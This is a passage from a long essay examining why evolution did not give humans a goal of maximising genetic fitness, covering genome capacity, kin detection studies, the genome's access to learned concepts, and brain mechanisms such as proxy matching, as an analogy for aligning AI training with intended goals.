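At 600 bits per generation, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this ever happened, because some selection was surely strong and some of it later reversed. At the same rate, the 12 million bits of the genetics textbook in the previous section would take 20,000 generations, or half a million years at 25 years each. At Worden's limit, they would take 300 million years. Both figures assume that selection worked on nothing else and that every step was useful. Adding idle DNA would not have made the process faster on either view. Even on MacKay's view, doubling the genome raises the rate by only about 40 per cent.

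### Does each gene pay a fixed price?

People who write about AI may mean any of three obstacles by the "genomic bottleneck", and only the third concerns genome size. First, what parents learn during their lives does not get into the genes they pass on. Second, genes act on the brain only through its development, so it may be easy for them to make a child more interested in people but very hard to make it know how to add. Third, a large genome is a disadvantage to the organism that carries it.

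Selection tolerates billions of idle bases in the genome, which suggests that copying extra DNA is not a serious burden, but this doesn't show that the genome could have held more working instructions. Idle DNA takes only materials and energy to copy, whereas working DNA also needs selection to keep removing its errors, and the amount of junk doesn't tell us how large that added burden is.

The objector has a good answer, which is that a gene persists if the advantage it gives is larger than the rate at which mutation destroys it, however many other genes there are. For instance, the textbook's 12 million bits would take up 6 million bases. With Galeota-Sprung and colleagues' figure of 5 harmful mutations per billion functional bases in each generation, a copy of the textbook would suffer about 0.03 harmful mutations per generation. If any one of them ruined it, the textbook would have to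 raise its carriers' reproduction by around 3 per cent to persist, whether the genome had a hundred other genes or a hundred thousand.

However, selection can arguably correct only a limited amount of mutation in each generation. In a stable population where each parent has *n* children, on average only one of them replaces the parent, so selection can provide at most log₂ *n* bits per generation to correct errors. If mutation destroys more than this, the genome loses function in every generation, and each new gene adds to the loss. Yudkowsky's bound has the same form. Assuming about 1 bit of selection per generation and one error per 100 million bases, he concluded that mammals could maintain at most 100 million bases of meaningful DNA, or 25 megabytes.

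The dispute depends on how many harmful variants one death can remove. If it is about one, the supply argument is right, and extra genes compete for upkeep. In a sexually reproducing species, individuals that fail to breed tend to carry more harmful variants than average, so one death removes many. Hledík and colleagues' formulas show how large the difference can be. With *N*ₑ at 10,000, one mutation per 100 million bases and the same cost of 0.03, strong selection on separate sites can maintain about 2 million bits. Very weak selection could in theory maintain 30 billion, five times what the human genome can hold. They leave open how much any real organism maintains.

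Their simulations mostly support a fixed cost per instruction. When genes recombined freely and selection was weak, 10,000 sites held about as much information as they would have if each had evolved alone. The sites began to interfere with one another only when the total cost reached about 0.1. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues' example of a genome that is 5 per cent functional has a total cost of roughly 0.006, so the amount of working DNA could increase several times over before the cost per instruction rose much. The comparison is rough because the simulated population again had only 40 members, but it suggests that humans were some way from the point at which one more useful instruction would have displaced another.

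### What extra DNA alone would have changed

More DNA would have helped in some ways. Weakly selected information takes up a lot of room, at less than a tenth of a bit per site in the simulation of 1,000 sites, so a longer genome could hold more of it. Extra copies of genes also help, because one copy can take on a new function while the other keeps the old one. Given enough time, a lineage with more DNA might have evolved finer adjustments to many traits, and perhaps a few more inborn skills.

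Extra DNA would have been much less likely to lead to a fitness goal. The genome already had billions of idle bases, and no such goal developed there. Another billion would not have changed the mutation rate per base, the population size or the drift threshold, and it would not have made a partial concept of genes any more useful to the person who had it. A lower mutation rate or a larger population would have increased the genome's capacity more than extra length, but neither would have made a partial concept more useful.

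## Did ancestral humans have any concept that could have served as a fitness goal?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gave the missing-concept explanation its best-known form. He starts from the fact that animals do not pass on in their genes what they learn during their lives, which he stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). His argument about fitness then runs as follows:

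1. Selection can change how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but it cannot write in a person's values directly, because people form those during their lives.
2. To pursue genetic fitness reliably, in new circumstances as well as familiar ones, a person needs a concept of it.
3. Ancestral people had no such concept.
4. Reward circuitry that would have made people value fitness, if only they had known about it, therefore did nothing for anyone's reproduction, and selection never favoured it.
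5. People today learn the concept with brains that selection tuned to other things, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they came to value it.

Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you don't know where the airport is and can only shape the fuselage before take-off. If he is right, the lack of a fitness goal needs no further explanation, and genome size has little to do with it. No one claims that ancestral people knew Hamilton's rule, so the dispute is over whether something they did know could have served as a fitness goal.

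### When people first had the concept

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* is right that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century. Charles Darwin published his theory of natural selection in 1859. Gregor Mendel worked out how peas inherit traits in the 1860s, but biologists took little notice until 1900, and the word "gene" came slightly later. Hamilton published the mathematics of inclusive fitness in 1964.

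Each discovery supplied something that a fitness goal needs. People who don't know about natural selection have no obvious reason to compare the number of their descendants with the number other people have. If they don't know about genes, it is unclear to them what descendants inherit, or why a nephew should count at all. They also need Hamilton's rule to work out how much a sister's child should count relative to their own.

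*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or 12,000 generations at 25 years each. Fewer than seven of those generations have passed since Darwin's book, and about two and a half since Hamilton's papers.

Even modern students already have a full set of desires by the time they learn about genetic fitness. *trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness*, an essay that imagines a god trying to make people care about their fitness, points out that children want warmth, food and safety, and want to be firemen, long before they can understand genetics.

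### Children, lineages and kin

Ancestral people knew who their children and grandchildren were, and they distinguished many kinds of relative. Some of Pope's critics think these ideas about descent could have served as a fitness goal, since a person can care about how many descendants they have or how powerful their family is without having heard of genes. In Genesis, God promises Abraham as many descendants as there are stars, which suggests that its audience wanted descendants. But Genesis is only indirect evidence about earlier periods, because it comes from a society of farmers and herders, to whom heirs and land mattered more than they do to most foragers.

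However, people often group their relatives in ways that don't match genetic relatedness. In a society that traces descent through men, a man's lineage includes his sons' children but not his daughters', although he is equally related to both. Many societies also use one word for siblings and the children of a father's brother or a mother's sister, and a different word for the children of a father's sister or a mother's brother. A man may be forbidden to marry the first kind of cousin and encouraged to marry the second, though his relatedness to both is normally 1/8.

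The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins used a similar point to attack the theory of kin selection in 1977. In a passage reproduced on a blog, *kin selection without brains* (2012), he wrote that fractions are rare in the world's languages and that hunters and gatherers generally have no counting system beyond three. He asked how animals were supposed to work out that first cousins are related by 1/8. This fails as an objection to Hamilton's rule, since affection can lead animals to help their relatives without any arithmetic. It is better evidence for the missing-concept explanation. Sahlins was probably too sweeping about counting, but people without fractions could hardly have had an explicit goal in which a cousin counts for an eighth.

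Customs can still follow relatedness to some extent without anyone calculating it. According to *The ethics and logistics of field-based genetic paternity studies*, inheritance through the female line occurs mostly in societies where men are less certain of being the father of their wives' children. But this pattern matches relatedness only loosely. Suppose husbands father a fraction *p* of their wives' children, and each of the other children has a different father. A man's average relatedness is then *p*/2 to his wife's child and (1 + *p*²)/8 to his sister's child. His sister's child is the closer relative only if *p* is below about 0.27. If *p* is 0.7, his relatedness is 0.35 to his wife's child and 0.19 to his sister's, so a man who wanted to spread his genes would generally do better to favour his wife's children.

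Even the idea of a biological father has varied. In much of lowland South America, people believe in partible paternity, the idea that several men can jointly father one child. Walker, Flinn and Hill (2010) compared 128 societies there in *Evolutionary history of partible paternity in lowland South America* and concluded that this belief may be up to twice as common as the correct belief that each child has one biological father. *Co-father relationships among the Suruí (Paiter) of Brazil* later listed 61 societies with partible paternity and 24 with single paternity. Many of these people farm, but *Relatedness Co residence and Shared Fatherhood among Ache Foragers of Paraguay* (2014) describes foragers who share the belief.

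The mistaken belief that a child can have more than one biological father can be useful. Mesoudi and Laland (2007) report that children with two recognised fathers are significantly more likely to reach reproductive age than children with one, possibly because the second man brings them extra food. These secondary fathers are men who slept with the mother around conception or during the pregnancy. A man who slept with her around conception could be the genetic father, so his help may not be wasted, but a man who first slept with her in the sixth month could not be. If he understood conception correctly, he might save his food for other children, leaving this child and its mother worse off. A more accurate concept of parenthood would therefore not have raised everyone's fitness, and an ancestral man who wanted "many children of my own" might have counted some who carried none of his genes.

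### How people track relatedness without knowing about genes

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, tested whether people have an evolved mechanism for identifying their siblings. People cannot see relatedness, so such a mechanism would have to rely on cues that correlated with it in ancestral conditions. Lieberman and colleagues proposed two cues. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, which almost always meant that the baby was a sibling. Only the older of two siblings can have this cue, because the younger was not yet born when the older was a newborn. The second is the number of years two children live together while adults are looking after them. In their model, the brain combines these cues into a kinship index, a single estimate of relatedness for each familiar person. It uses this index both to decide how much to help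 that person and to produce an aversion to sex with them.

More than 600 people took part, most of them around 20 years old. One group of 154 reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Others ranked 19 acts, from speeding to child molestation, by how wrong they were. The list included sex and marriage between a brother and sister. In two further tests, people said how disgusting they would find sexual contact with their own sibling. The researchers calculated the correlation between each answer and the number of years the siblings had lived together. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

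| Measure | Had not seen mother with the newborn | Had seen mother with the newborn |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | About 0 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sex with the sibling, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sex with the sibling, rated by men | 0.24 | −0.18 |

People who had seen their mother with the sibling as a baby, the better cue to kinship, were generous to the sibling and averse to incest however long the two had shared a home. People without that cue reached the same levels of generosity and aversion only after living with the sibling for 14 to 18 years. Because both responses followed the same pattern, Lieberman and colleagues inferred that they depend on a single estimate of kinship.

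They also tried to rule out the possibility that years together were just a sign of a stable or traditional family. If they were, people who grew up with a sibling of either sex for longer should have condemned incest more strongly. But years spent living with a sibling of the same sex, with whom there is no risk of conceiving a child, made no difference to their moral judgements. Years together also did not predict how generous people were in general.

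Stepsiblings and adoptive siblings are the most revealing cases because people know they are not genetic relatives. The longer people had lived with an older step or adoptive sibling, the more they helped that sibling (a correlation of 0.38, from only 22 pairs). Men were also more disgusted at the thought of sex with an older step or adoptive sister the longer they had lived with her (0.47, from only 16 pairs). These results agree with older anthropological studies, which found that unrelated children raised together as crèche-mates or future spouses later had lower rates of marriage or fertility, and more divorce and infidelity.

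Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the number of years siblings have lived together predicts people's responses better than their beliefs about kinship do. Among people with older siblings, this is true of the three measures of incest aversion but not of altruism. Belief about whether a sibling was full, half or step still correlated with altruism at 0.29 after the researchers controlled for years together, whereas years together correlated at only 0.12, which was marginal, after they controlled for belief. So being told that a brother has a different father, for example, may affect how much people help him. This cannot be settled from the study, because people's beliefs about kinship are nearly always correct, which makes them hard to separate from relatedness itself.

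Later work supports the general picture better than the details. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, confirmed that seeing one's mother with a newborn matters. But among men without that cue, an age gap of less than about three years with a sister predicted stronger aversion, which suggests that early childhood matters more than Lieberman and colleagues thought. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found an effect of living with a same-sex sibling but not an opposite-sex one, the reverse of the earlier result, though its data set was small. In a large population sample, *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* found that people's choices between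 incestuous scenarios closely followed the predictions of inclusive fitness theory, but the data could not show whether the cause was an evolved mechanism or cultural norms.

If the kinship index exists, it weakens one step in Pope's argument, because selection could then build motives that respond to relatedness without people first discovering what relatedness is. Lieberman and colleagues point out that a child could not have learned the cues from scratch, since it would already need to know who its relatives were to find out which cues predict relatedness. Selection must therefore have supplied the cues and the motives together, and in principle it could have done the same for fitness.

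But the index does very little of what a fitness goal requires. It gives an estimate for each familiar person and affects how one feels about them. Nothing in the study suggests that people can use it to work out which of two plans would leave more copies of their genes in a hundred years. To evolve that ability, people would have needed cues to the distant results of their choices, and such cues are much harder to find than the sight of one's mother with a baby. *trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* describes an imagined god who faces the same problem. Over many generations, he clones people who correctly predict whether a sexual act will lead to a child and kills those who don't. He then selects in the same way for people who have sex only when it will lead to a child. The resulting people can sense whether sex will lead to conception and they like fertile sex, but they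 still have no concept of fitness.

### The objection from grandchildren

Pope's critics have a stronger case when they turn to grandchildren. Without knowing anything about DNA, early humans could count their grandchildren, at least roughly, and compare the total with their neighbours'. That total is a good proxy for fitness, and a better one than the number of children, because it leaves out children who died young or never had families of their own. It misses help given to siblings and cousins, but a person with twice as many surviving grandchildren as everyone else would usually have spread their genes very well. If people lacked a fitness goal only because they lacked a suitable concept, selection should have given them an overriding desire for more surviving grandchildren.

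Evolution evidently did not give humans a strong desire for as many grandchildren as possible. One objector reports that picturing a couple of grandchildren feels slightly nicer than picturing none, but that picturing a hundred feels worse because of the noise and the loss of calm. Day to day, wanting to read books motivates this person far more than any thought of descendants. The objector does have motives connected with children, such as delight in the funny ways they misunderstand things, but comfort, curiosity and status almost always outweigh them. The objector thinks that someone who had a simple wish for more grandchildren in place of all these motives would have higher fitness, certainly now and probably in the ancestral environment too. A missing concept therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

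It is unclear how far people lack this wish. The report that they do comes from one person who likes quiet and books, while others say they know people, mostly women, who make all their major decisions with the number and prospects of their children in mind. Parents in many societies have gone to great trouble to marry off their sons and daughters. *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* grants that selection partly succeeded, since people do care about their children and sometimes about their bloodline.

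The discomfort at a hundred grandchildren is also weak evidence. In a population of constant size, the average person has two children who reproduce, and so four grandchildren who do. Some people have none and a few have twenty or more, but hardly anyone in the Pleistocene faced a choice between twenty and a hundred. A desire for grandchildren that grew up to twenty and then levelled off would have given almost the same fitness as one with no limit, so there would have been little selection against the levelling-off.

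A motive can be important without occupying most of a person's day. A forager who cared only about her grandchildren would still have spent most of her time finding food. A better test is what people do when the wish for descendants conflicts with other wishes, and here the objector has a stronger case. Plenty of people who could afford another child choose comfort, work or freedom instead, and do not feel that they have failed at the main purpose of their lives. Many people do want descendants, but they also want other things, and the strength of the wish varies a great deal.

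So the objection shows that the missing concept does not explain everything, but it does not show that the concept is irrelevant. People who want descendants mostly want children and grandchildren they can know and love, and few care for its own sake whether these descendants carry copies of their DNA. We would expect this if selection could build motives only around things that ancestral people could recognise. The missing concept helps to explain why people want grandchildren rather than copies of their genes, but it cannot explain why they do not want grandchildren more strongly.

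### What a concept needs before selection can favour it

Defenders of the missing-concept explanation answer that having a concept was never supposed to be enough. For selection to build a desire for something, they say, four conditions must hold:

- people at least sometimes want it and use it in making plans;
- they carry the plans out;
- the plans succeed, so that the planners leave more descendants than people who followed their ordinary drives;
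- people differ in how strongly they want it, and some of that difference comes from their genes.

Genetic fitness failed the first condition because ancestral humans had no concept of it and so could not plan around it. A desire for grandchildren may have met that condition but failed one of the others.

The success of the plans is the most doubtful of these. A young woman would have had to wait twenty years or more to see how many grandchildren her choices brought her, which is too late to learn from her mistakes. She would have had to foresee, for example, that a friendship would later help her daughter find a husband. If her forecasts were poor, the wish would have done little to increase the number of her descendants.

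The reply is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to refute. Whenever people lack a strong desire for something their ancestors understood, a defender can say that one of the other conditions failed. One defender concedes that the account is consistent with the evidence about grandchildren but does not necessarily explain it better than rival accounts do. To show that it does, defenders would have to say in advance which conditions a given goal met. Arranged marriage is a promising test case. Parents who arrange marriages plan for grandchildren, carry out their plans, and see the results within a few years. If genes affected how much parents cared about having grandchildren, and the parents who cared most had more of them over many generations, selection should have made the desire strong. If the desire were weak in such societies, that would count against the reply.

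The four conditions also imply that a concept of genetic fitness was necessary for selection to produce a fitness goal, but not sufficient. Even if every ancestral human had known about genes, selection could have favoured the goal only if people's plans for achieving it worked and they inherited differences in the desire for it.

### People who now understand fitness

Millions of people have now learned what inclusive fitness is, and very few of them pursue it. On Pope's account, our ancestors' lack of the concept could still explain this, because the desire for fitness would come from inherited circuitry, and selection has had almost no time to produce any since people learned the concept.

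A rough calculation shows how little a desire to maximise fitness could have spread since 1964. Suppose that one person in a thousand carries a gene variant that makes anyone who learns about fitness want to maximise it, and that carriers leave 10 per cent more descendants, which is a very large advantage. If children resemble their parents, as in the moth example, the variant's odds grow by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. After three generations, slightly more time than has passed since 1964, its frequency has risen from 0.1 per cent to 0.13 per cent. It needs about 72 generations, or 1,800 years, to reach half the population. With a 1 per cent advantage, it needs about 700 generations, or more than 17,000 years. The essay *trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* offers a similar guess, that people might evolve a ready-made place for the concept in their motives within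 tens to thousands of generations if their society made knowledge of fitness extremely valuable to everyone in it.

A commenter called mr ubik compares evolving a fitness goal with evolving the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Selection could not favour adults who digested milk well until people kept animals and milked them. Dairying is roughly 9,000 years old, yet most of the world's adults still digest milk sugar poorly. Milk was also the easier problem, because every baby already makes the enzyme that digests milk sugar, and a small change was enough to keep it switched on in adults. Nobody has found a similarly small change that would make people want whatever they learn to call fitness.

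Modern people's indifference to genetic fitness is therefore little evidence of why our ancestors lacked a fitness goal, because limited capacity, a missing concept and weak selection all predict it. It does count against the simple idea that an intelligent creature that understands what selection favoured will adopt it as a goal. Most biology students still love their children and sweet food after learning that these loves came from selection for fitness.

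Even if more people said they wanted fitness, that would not show that they valued genetic fitness itself. *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* describes a hypothetical culture that teaches children from an early age to care for others in proportion to shared genes. Many would comply to win approval, and might stop if they moved somewhere with different values. Others might reason that, since all living things have DNA and a common ancestor, they should care about the total number of living things.

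## Can genes attach a motive to a concept that the brain has to learn?

Even if ancestral people had had a concept of fitness, their genes would have needed a way to connect a motive to it. This is difficult because a brain forms most of its concepts during life, from whatever the person sees, hears and does. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can connect motives directly to the senses but hardly ever to a learned concept.

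Turner's main example is the fear of death. A child learns the idea of death from a dead bird, a funeral and what adults tell her, and the nerve cells that come to represent it probably differ from one child to the next. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to lay down a circuit that responds only when a person thinks about death, and do so before the idea existed. The access problem is that genes can't easily target a concept that the brain learns, because its location in the brain isn't fixed in advance. Turner thinks this problem also applies to thoughts about power, cheating, family and other people's status.

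Unlike learned concepts, sensory signals enter the brain at fixed places. Signals from the eye enter through retinal ganglion cells, which are in a predictable place in everyone. Genes could therefore wire those cells to a circuit that responds to a cute face and triggers a feeling of reward.

Turner accepts that genes influence what people think and want. Genes help build the whole brain, including every concept it ends up with, much as a programmer who writes a training procedure indirectly produces everything a neural network learns. But the programmer cannot say beforehand which part of the network will represent trees. Turner thinks the genome likewise cannot specify where a concept will form, because the cortex, where he expects most concepts to form, probably starts out with random connections. Even the general area that handles language varies from person to person.

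### The argument from blindness

Concepts may form in predictable places. Everyone's visual cortex first learns to detect edges, then shapes, and the concept of a person might usually form a certain distance further along. If so, genes could build a circuit that checks that spot.

Turner answers that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit that read the place where sighted people store the concept of a person would read the wrong place in a blind person's brain, so blind people would lack whatever concern for others the circuit produced. But they care about other people as much as anyone does, so either the circuit does not exist or it is not an important source of that concern.

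This argument is weaker than Turner thinks. In 2020 neuroscientists at MIT scanned the brains of people blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed faces, and found the strongest responses in roughly the same region that responds when sighted people see faces. So some categories seem to end up in similar parts of the brain even without visual experience. But a region that responds to faces is very different from a concept such as death or status, and nobody has found a predictable location for those.

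Genes might also pick out a concept without encoding its location in the brain. They could in principle store the equivalent of ten rough pictures of trees, and the mature brain could look for the cells that respond most strongly to all ten. The brain might identify death in the same way, as whatever follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. Turner's side replies that "severe illness" and "unable to act" are themselves learned concepts, so genes would have to pick those out first. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner led to the essay, adds that an inborn fear of death may be unnecessary. He argues that people can see what they would lose by dying, just as they would hate to have an arm turned into a balloon animal because they can see what they would lose, though selection never prepared them for it.

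Turner argues that at least one of three possibilities must be true. Genes may solve the access problem in a way that AI designers could copy, they may solve it in a way that designers could not copy, or they may be unable to access most of the interesting things in human thought. He favours the last. At first he gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 8 per cent, then lowered it to 3 per cent in August 2022.

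That last change was partly due to Daniel Lehrman, a psychologist who in the 1950s criticised the habit of calling behaviour innate without investigating further. Konrad Lorenz had treated pecking in chicks as inborn, but Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. This is a good reason to ask how a behaviour develops, but not to lower the estimate, since a genome that reliably produces those movements also reliably produces pecking.

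### A crude detector that trains a better one

Jacob Cannell thinks evolution has solved the access problem many times, by a method he calls proxy matching. Genes build a simple detector that responds to roughly the right things early in life, while the learning parts of the brain form a much better representation of the same things. Because the two are active at the same moments, the brain can link them, and the learned representation gradually takes over the detector's role. The detector can be very crude, as long as it fits the intended concept better than it fits anything else the young brain has learned.

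Imprinting is his main evidence. Goslings become attached to a conspicuous object that they see about 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and then follow it. The object is nearly always their mother, but they will also follow a person, a boot or a box. We would expect such mistakes from a detector that responds to something like "large, nearby and moving". After imprinting, a gosling can tell its own mother from other geese, which the detector alone could not do.

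Experiments on chicks have separated the inborn part of a preference from the learned part. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn's group at Cambridge damaged a small region of the chick forebrain. Chicks that had been exposed to a red box then showed hardly any preference for it, while chicks exposed to a stuffed junglefowl still preferred the junglefowl. The damage removed most of what the chicks learned but left an inborn attraction to things shaped like a hen. Human newborns also have a crude face detector, since within an hour of birth they turn further to follow a simple drawing of a face than a scrambled one.

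Parental love could develop in a similar way. Suppose that genes build a detector for large eyes, a round head, a particular smell and a certain pitch of crying. A new mother spends weeks close to one baby who sets it off, while her brain forms a detailed concept of that baby. Soon the baby's name or an empty cot is enough to make her feel tender. The child will look quite different at fifteen, so the concept has to keep changing and the motive has to stay attached to it. This would also explain love for an adopted child, who sets off the same detector.

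Cannell extends the idea to more abstract feelings. In jealousy, attraction first picks out one person. Other detectors then respond to signs of interest between that person and someone else, such as long looks, laughter and touching, until the brain links jealousy to the thought "the person I want is attracted to another". This is conjecture, but it shows how a motive could become attached to a fairly abstract concept in steps, as long as each step has a sign the senses can detect.

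Turner's side does not think imprinting solves the access problem, because a gosling's mother is visible and so was never inaccessible. The dispute is partly about words. Ngo remarked that a method one person considers roundabout may, to another, count as directly specifying a value. Both sides agree that genes can guide motives through the senses, but disagree about how abstract a concept genes can reach this way.

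### A learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), gives a more detailed account of how a crude detector could train a learned one. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. It starts with random connections and learns its contents during life. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits in detail, and these circuits produce the basic rewards and reactions, such as hunger, pain and alarm.

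Some neuroscientists think the cell types in each part support this division. The cortex and cerebellum grow larger mostly by repeating similar modules, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised cell types. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also endorses the division.

Byrnes uses fear of spiders to explain how the two parts connect. A circuit in the brainstem triggers alarm in response to small, skittering shapes. It also reacts to centipedes, and it misses a poisonous spider that sits still. A group of cells in the striatum or amygdala, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, receives signals from the learning part and learns to predict the alarm. Whenever the alarm goes off, the predictor strengthens its connections to whatever the person is thinking about. Eventually the predictor can set off the alarm by itself, so a person feels nervous when told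 there is a spider behind them.

This works only if the person is thinking about the right thing. Someone who is daydreaming about a singer when a spider runs across the floor could learn to fear the singer. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider before the predictor learns much.

He also thinks that faces, voices and ways of walking set off a signal in the steering part that another person is present. A predictor trained on this signal could respond when somebody merely thinks about another person. If so, genes have built something close to the detector that Turner considered unlikely, without specifying where the concept of a person would form. In a blind person, voices and touch could train the same predictor.

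Byrnes regards the two-part division, the inborn detectors, and the predictors as very well established, but calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified. The May 2026 version is still a preprint. The general mechanism is plausible because each piece resembles something animals are known to do, such as learning what predicts a shock. It is much less certain that compassion or the wish for approval works this way.

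### Goals set through the body

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks Turner overlooked how much evolution had built before the cortex. Animals had to find food, avoid danger and reproduce long before they had large brains, and even organisms without nerve cells do these things. Early animals therefore had control systems that kept the body in certain states. When the cortex evolved, genes could connect it to those systems through interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body.

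Hunger is the simplest case. Older circuits measure the body's need for food, which takes a good deal of computation, and the cortex receives the result as a feeling. Genes only have to fix "not hungry" as the state to aim for. The cortex then learns what brings that state about, so bread, money and the way to the market all come to matter. On this view, the brain forms concepts partly to predict bodily states, so a learned concept is already connected to those states and genes don't need to locate it. To illustrate the connection, Kulveit invites the reader to imagine a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and notice how the body responds.

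*Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) supports his starting point, arguing that mammals elaborated older spinal and brainstem circuits, many of which remain essential. Berntson and Khalsa (2021), in *Neural Circuits of Interoception*, describe pathways that carry bodily signals up to the cortex and others through which the brain regulates the body. Turner accepts that older control circuits matter and that his essay should have discussed them. But he asks what evidence shows that genes use these circuits to access abstract concepts, and neither paper settles that question.

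Sheep show how a bodily signal can pick out an animal's own young. When a ewe gives birth, the stretching of her birth canal releases oxytocin in her brain. For the next few hours she readily learns the smell of the lamb in front of her, and afterwards she drives other lambs away. Researchers have induced ewes to accept strange lambs by stimulating the birth canal. The lamb beside a ewe just after she gives birth is almost always her own, so she needs no idea of descent.

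In people, birth and breastfeeding could play a similar part, though human mothers are far less strict about whose baby they care for. A baby's crying is also distressing, and holding a calm baby is pleasant. If the cortex learns to predict these feelings, it will form plans to keep the child fed and safe. A father has to rely on other signals, including those from holding and feeding the baby.

### Why these routes do not reach copies of genes

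All three accounts can explain love of one's own child, because the child can be seen, heard, smelled and held. None of them has a comparable starting point for "copies of my genes", because the senses cannot detect these copies and no bodily state tracks how many there are. The cues people use to recognise their siblings would only train a motive towards the siblings themselves.

A modern biologist has the concept of genes, so it may seem that her motives could attach to it when she becomes a mother. A simple model of animal learning shows why this is unlikely. Let the signal from the infant detector be 1 when her baby is near and 0 otherwise. The predictor adds up the weights of all the concepts she is thinking about, and each of those weights then changes by the rule

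change in weight = 0.5 × (signal − prediction).

Suppose her weight for "my baby" starts at 0. The first time she thinks of the baby while the baby is near, the weight rises to 0.5, then to 0.75, and after ten times it is 0.999. She then starts to think about copies of her genes while holding the baby. The prediction is already almost perfect, so the error is only 0.001 and the weight for gene copies rises by 0.0005. Psychologists call this blocking, and Leon Kamin demonstrated it in rats in the 1960s. Rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned very little about a light he later added to the noise.

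If she had thought of both concepts from the first day, each would have gained a weight of 0.5. Suppose she then gives a lecture on genetics with no baby in the room. The signal is 0, so her weight for gene copies falls to 0.25. More lectures reduce it further, while time with the baby adds the lost weight to "my baby". The predictor ends up attached to the concept that best predicts the signal.

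Learned motives can still extend beyond the situations that first produced them. A man who learns from a letter that he has a grown-up daughter may long to meet her, although he has never seen or held her. Other experiences and what his society teaches about fatherhood have given his concept of "my child" emotional weight. This seems to be about as close as these mechanisms bring people to caring about genetic descent. The same man would probably feel little if he heard that a laboratory had made a million copies of his DNA.

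### What more DNA could add

A larger genome could build more detectors, perhaps for family resemblance or a relative's smell, and people might then favour their kin more accurately. But it would not make it easier to locate a concept that forms in a different place in every brain. Suppose the concept of fitness was equally likely to form at any of a million places. A circuit wired to one fixed place would reach it in one person in a million. Ten thousand such circuits, each wired to a different place, would reach it in one person in a hundred, but would also attach the same motive to about 10,000 other concepts in everybody.

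More DNA could avoid the access problem by making the concept itself inborn, at a location in the brain that the genes fix. One reply to Turner proposes that people are born with a coarse model of the world, including other people, and that learning fills in the detail. Genes could then attach motives to anything in the coarse model, but not to concepts that exist only in the learned detail. Limited genome capacity could therefore be part of the explanation, since a larger genome could in principle hold a richer inborn model. But to include fitness, that model would need inborn knowledge of genes and how they spread, which would take a lot of DNA to encode.

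The missing-concept explanation also depends on the access problem. Even if ancestral people had known about genes, a liking for children, siblings and nephews would have fitted both "my family" and "copies of my genes". For the motive to attach to genes, some detectable signal would have had to distinguish the two, such as one triggered by an unknown biological child but not by an adopted child at home. Without the concept, the motive could not have attached to "copies of my genes", however many detectors the genome could build.

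## Would wanting fitness itself have left more descendants than wanting food, sex and status?

Even if ancestral people had had a concept of fitness and their genes could have attached a motive to it, the motive would have spread only if people who wanted fitness left more descendants than neighbours who just wanted food, sex and status. Our ancestors had few ways to find out which actions raise fitness, so they may not have gained the advantage that usually comes from pursuing a goal directly rather than pursuing something close to it.

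### Why experience is a poor guide to fitness

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, consider a hunter-gatherer who has no specialised drives and must learn everything by general reasoning. She might work out that sex produces children and conclude that she should have sex at every opportunity, but sex with her brother would be a serious mistake. If she then learns to avoid sex with relatives, she can't safely extend that lesson to helping them, since refusing to help would also lower her fitness. What counts as a mistake depends on the kind of decision, so a lesson from one part of life can mislead her in another.

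She also never learns how her choices affected the spread of her genes. When her brother asks for food, she cannot observe how much she should give, and other people's advice is unreliable because their genetic interests differ from hers. Let *C* be the number of children that helping would cost her and *B* the number her brother would gain. By Hamilton's rule, she should help if *B* is more than 2*C*. Her mother is equally related to the children of both and does best if she helps whenever *B* is more than *C*, while her brother does best if she helps whenever *B* is more than *C*/2. If helping costs her one child and gives him one and a half, her mother and brother both have a genetic interest in persuading her to help, although fewer copies of her genes would be passed on. A woman who wanted fitness but had no inborn sense of how much to help would therefore be easy to exploit.

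Even someone who could watch several generations would struggle to tell which way of life leaves more descendants, because family size depends heavily on chance. Suppose that people have two surviving children on average, with only random variation around that number, and that some way of life raises the average to 2.2. An observer would have to compare about 420 people living each way before the expected difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. For an advantage of 1 per cent, she would need about 40,000 people in each group. Under selection, a variant that raises reproduction by 1 per cent tends to spread over thousands of lives even if no one notices the difference.

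Cosmides and Tooby add that general reasoning has too many possibilities to consider. Ten possible actions at each of ten steps make 10 billion plans, and a mind without specialised knowledge cannot rule most of them out.

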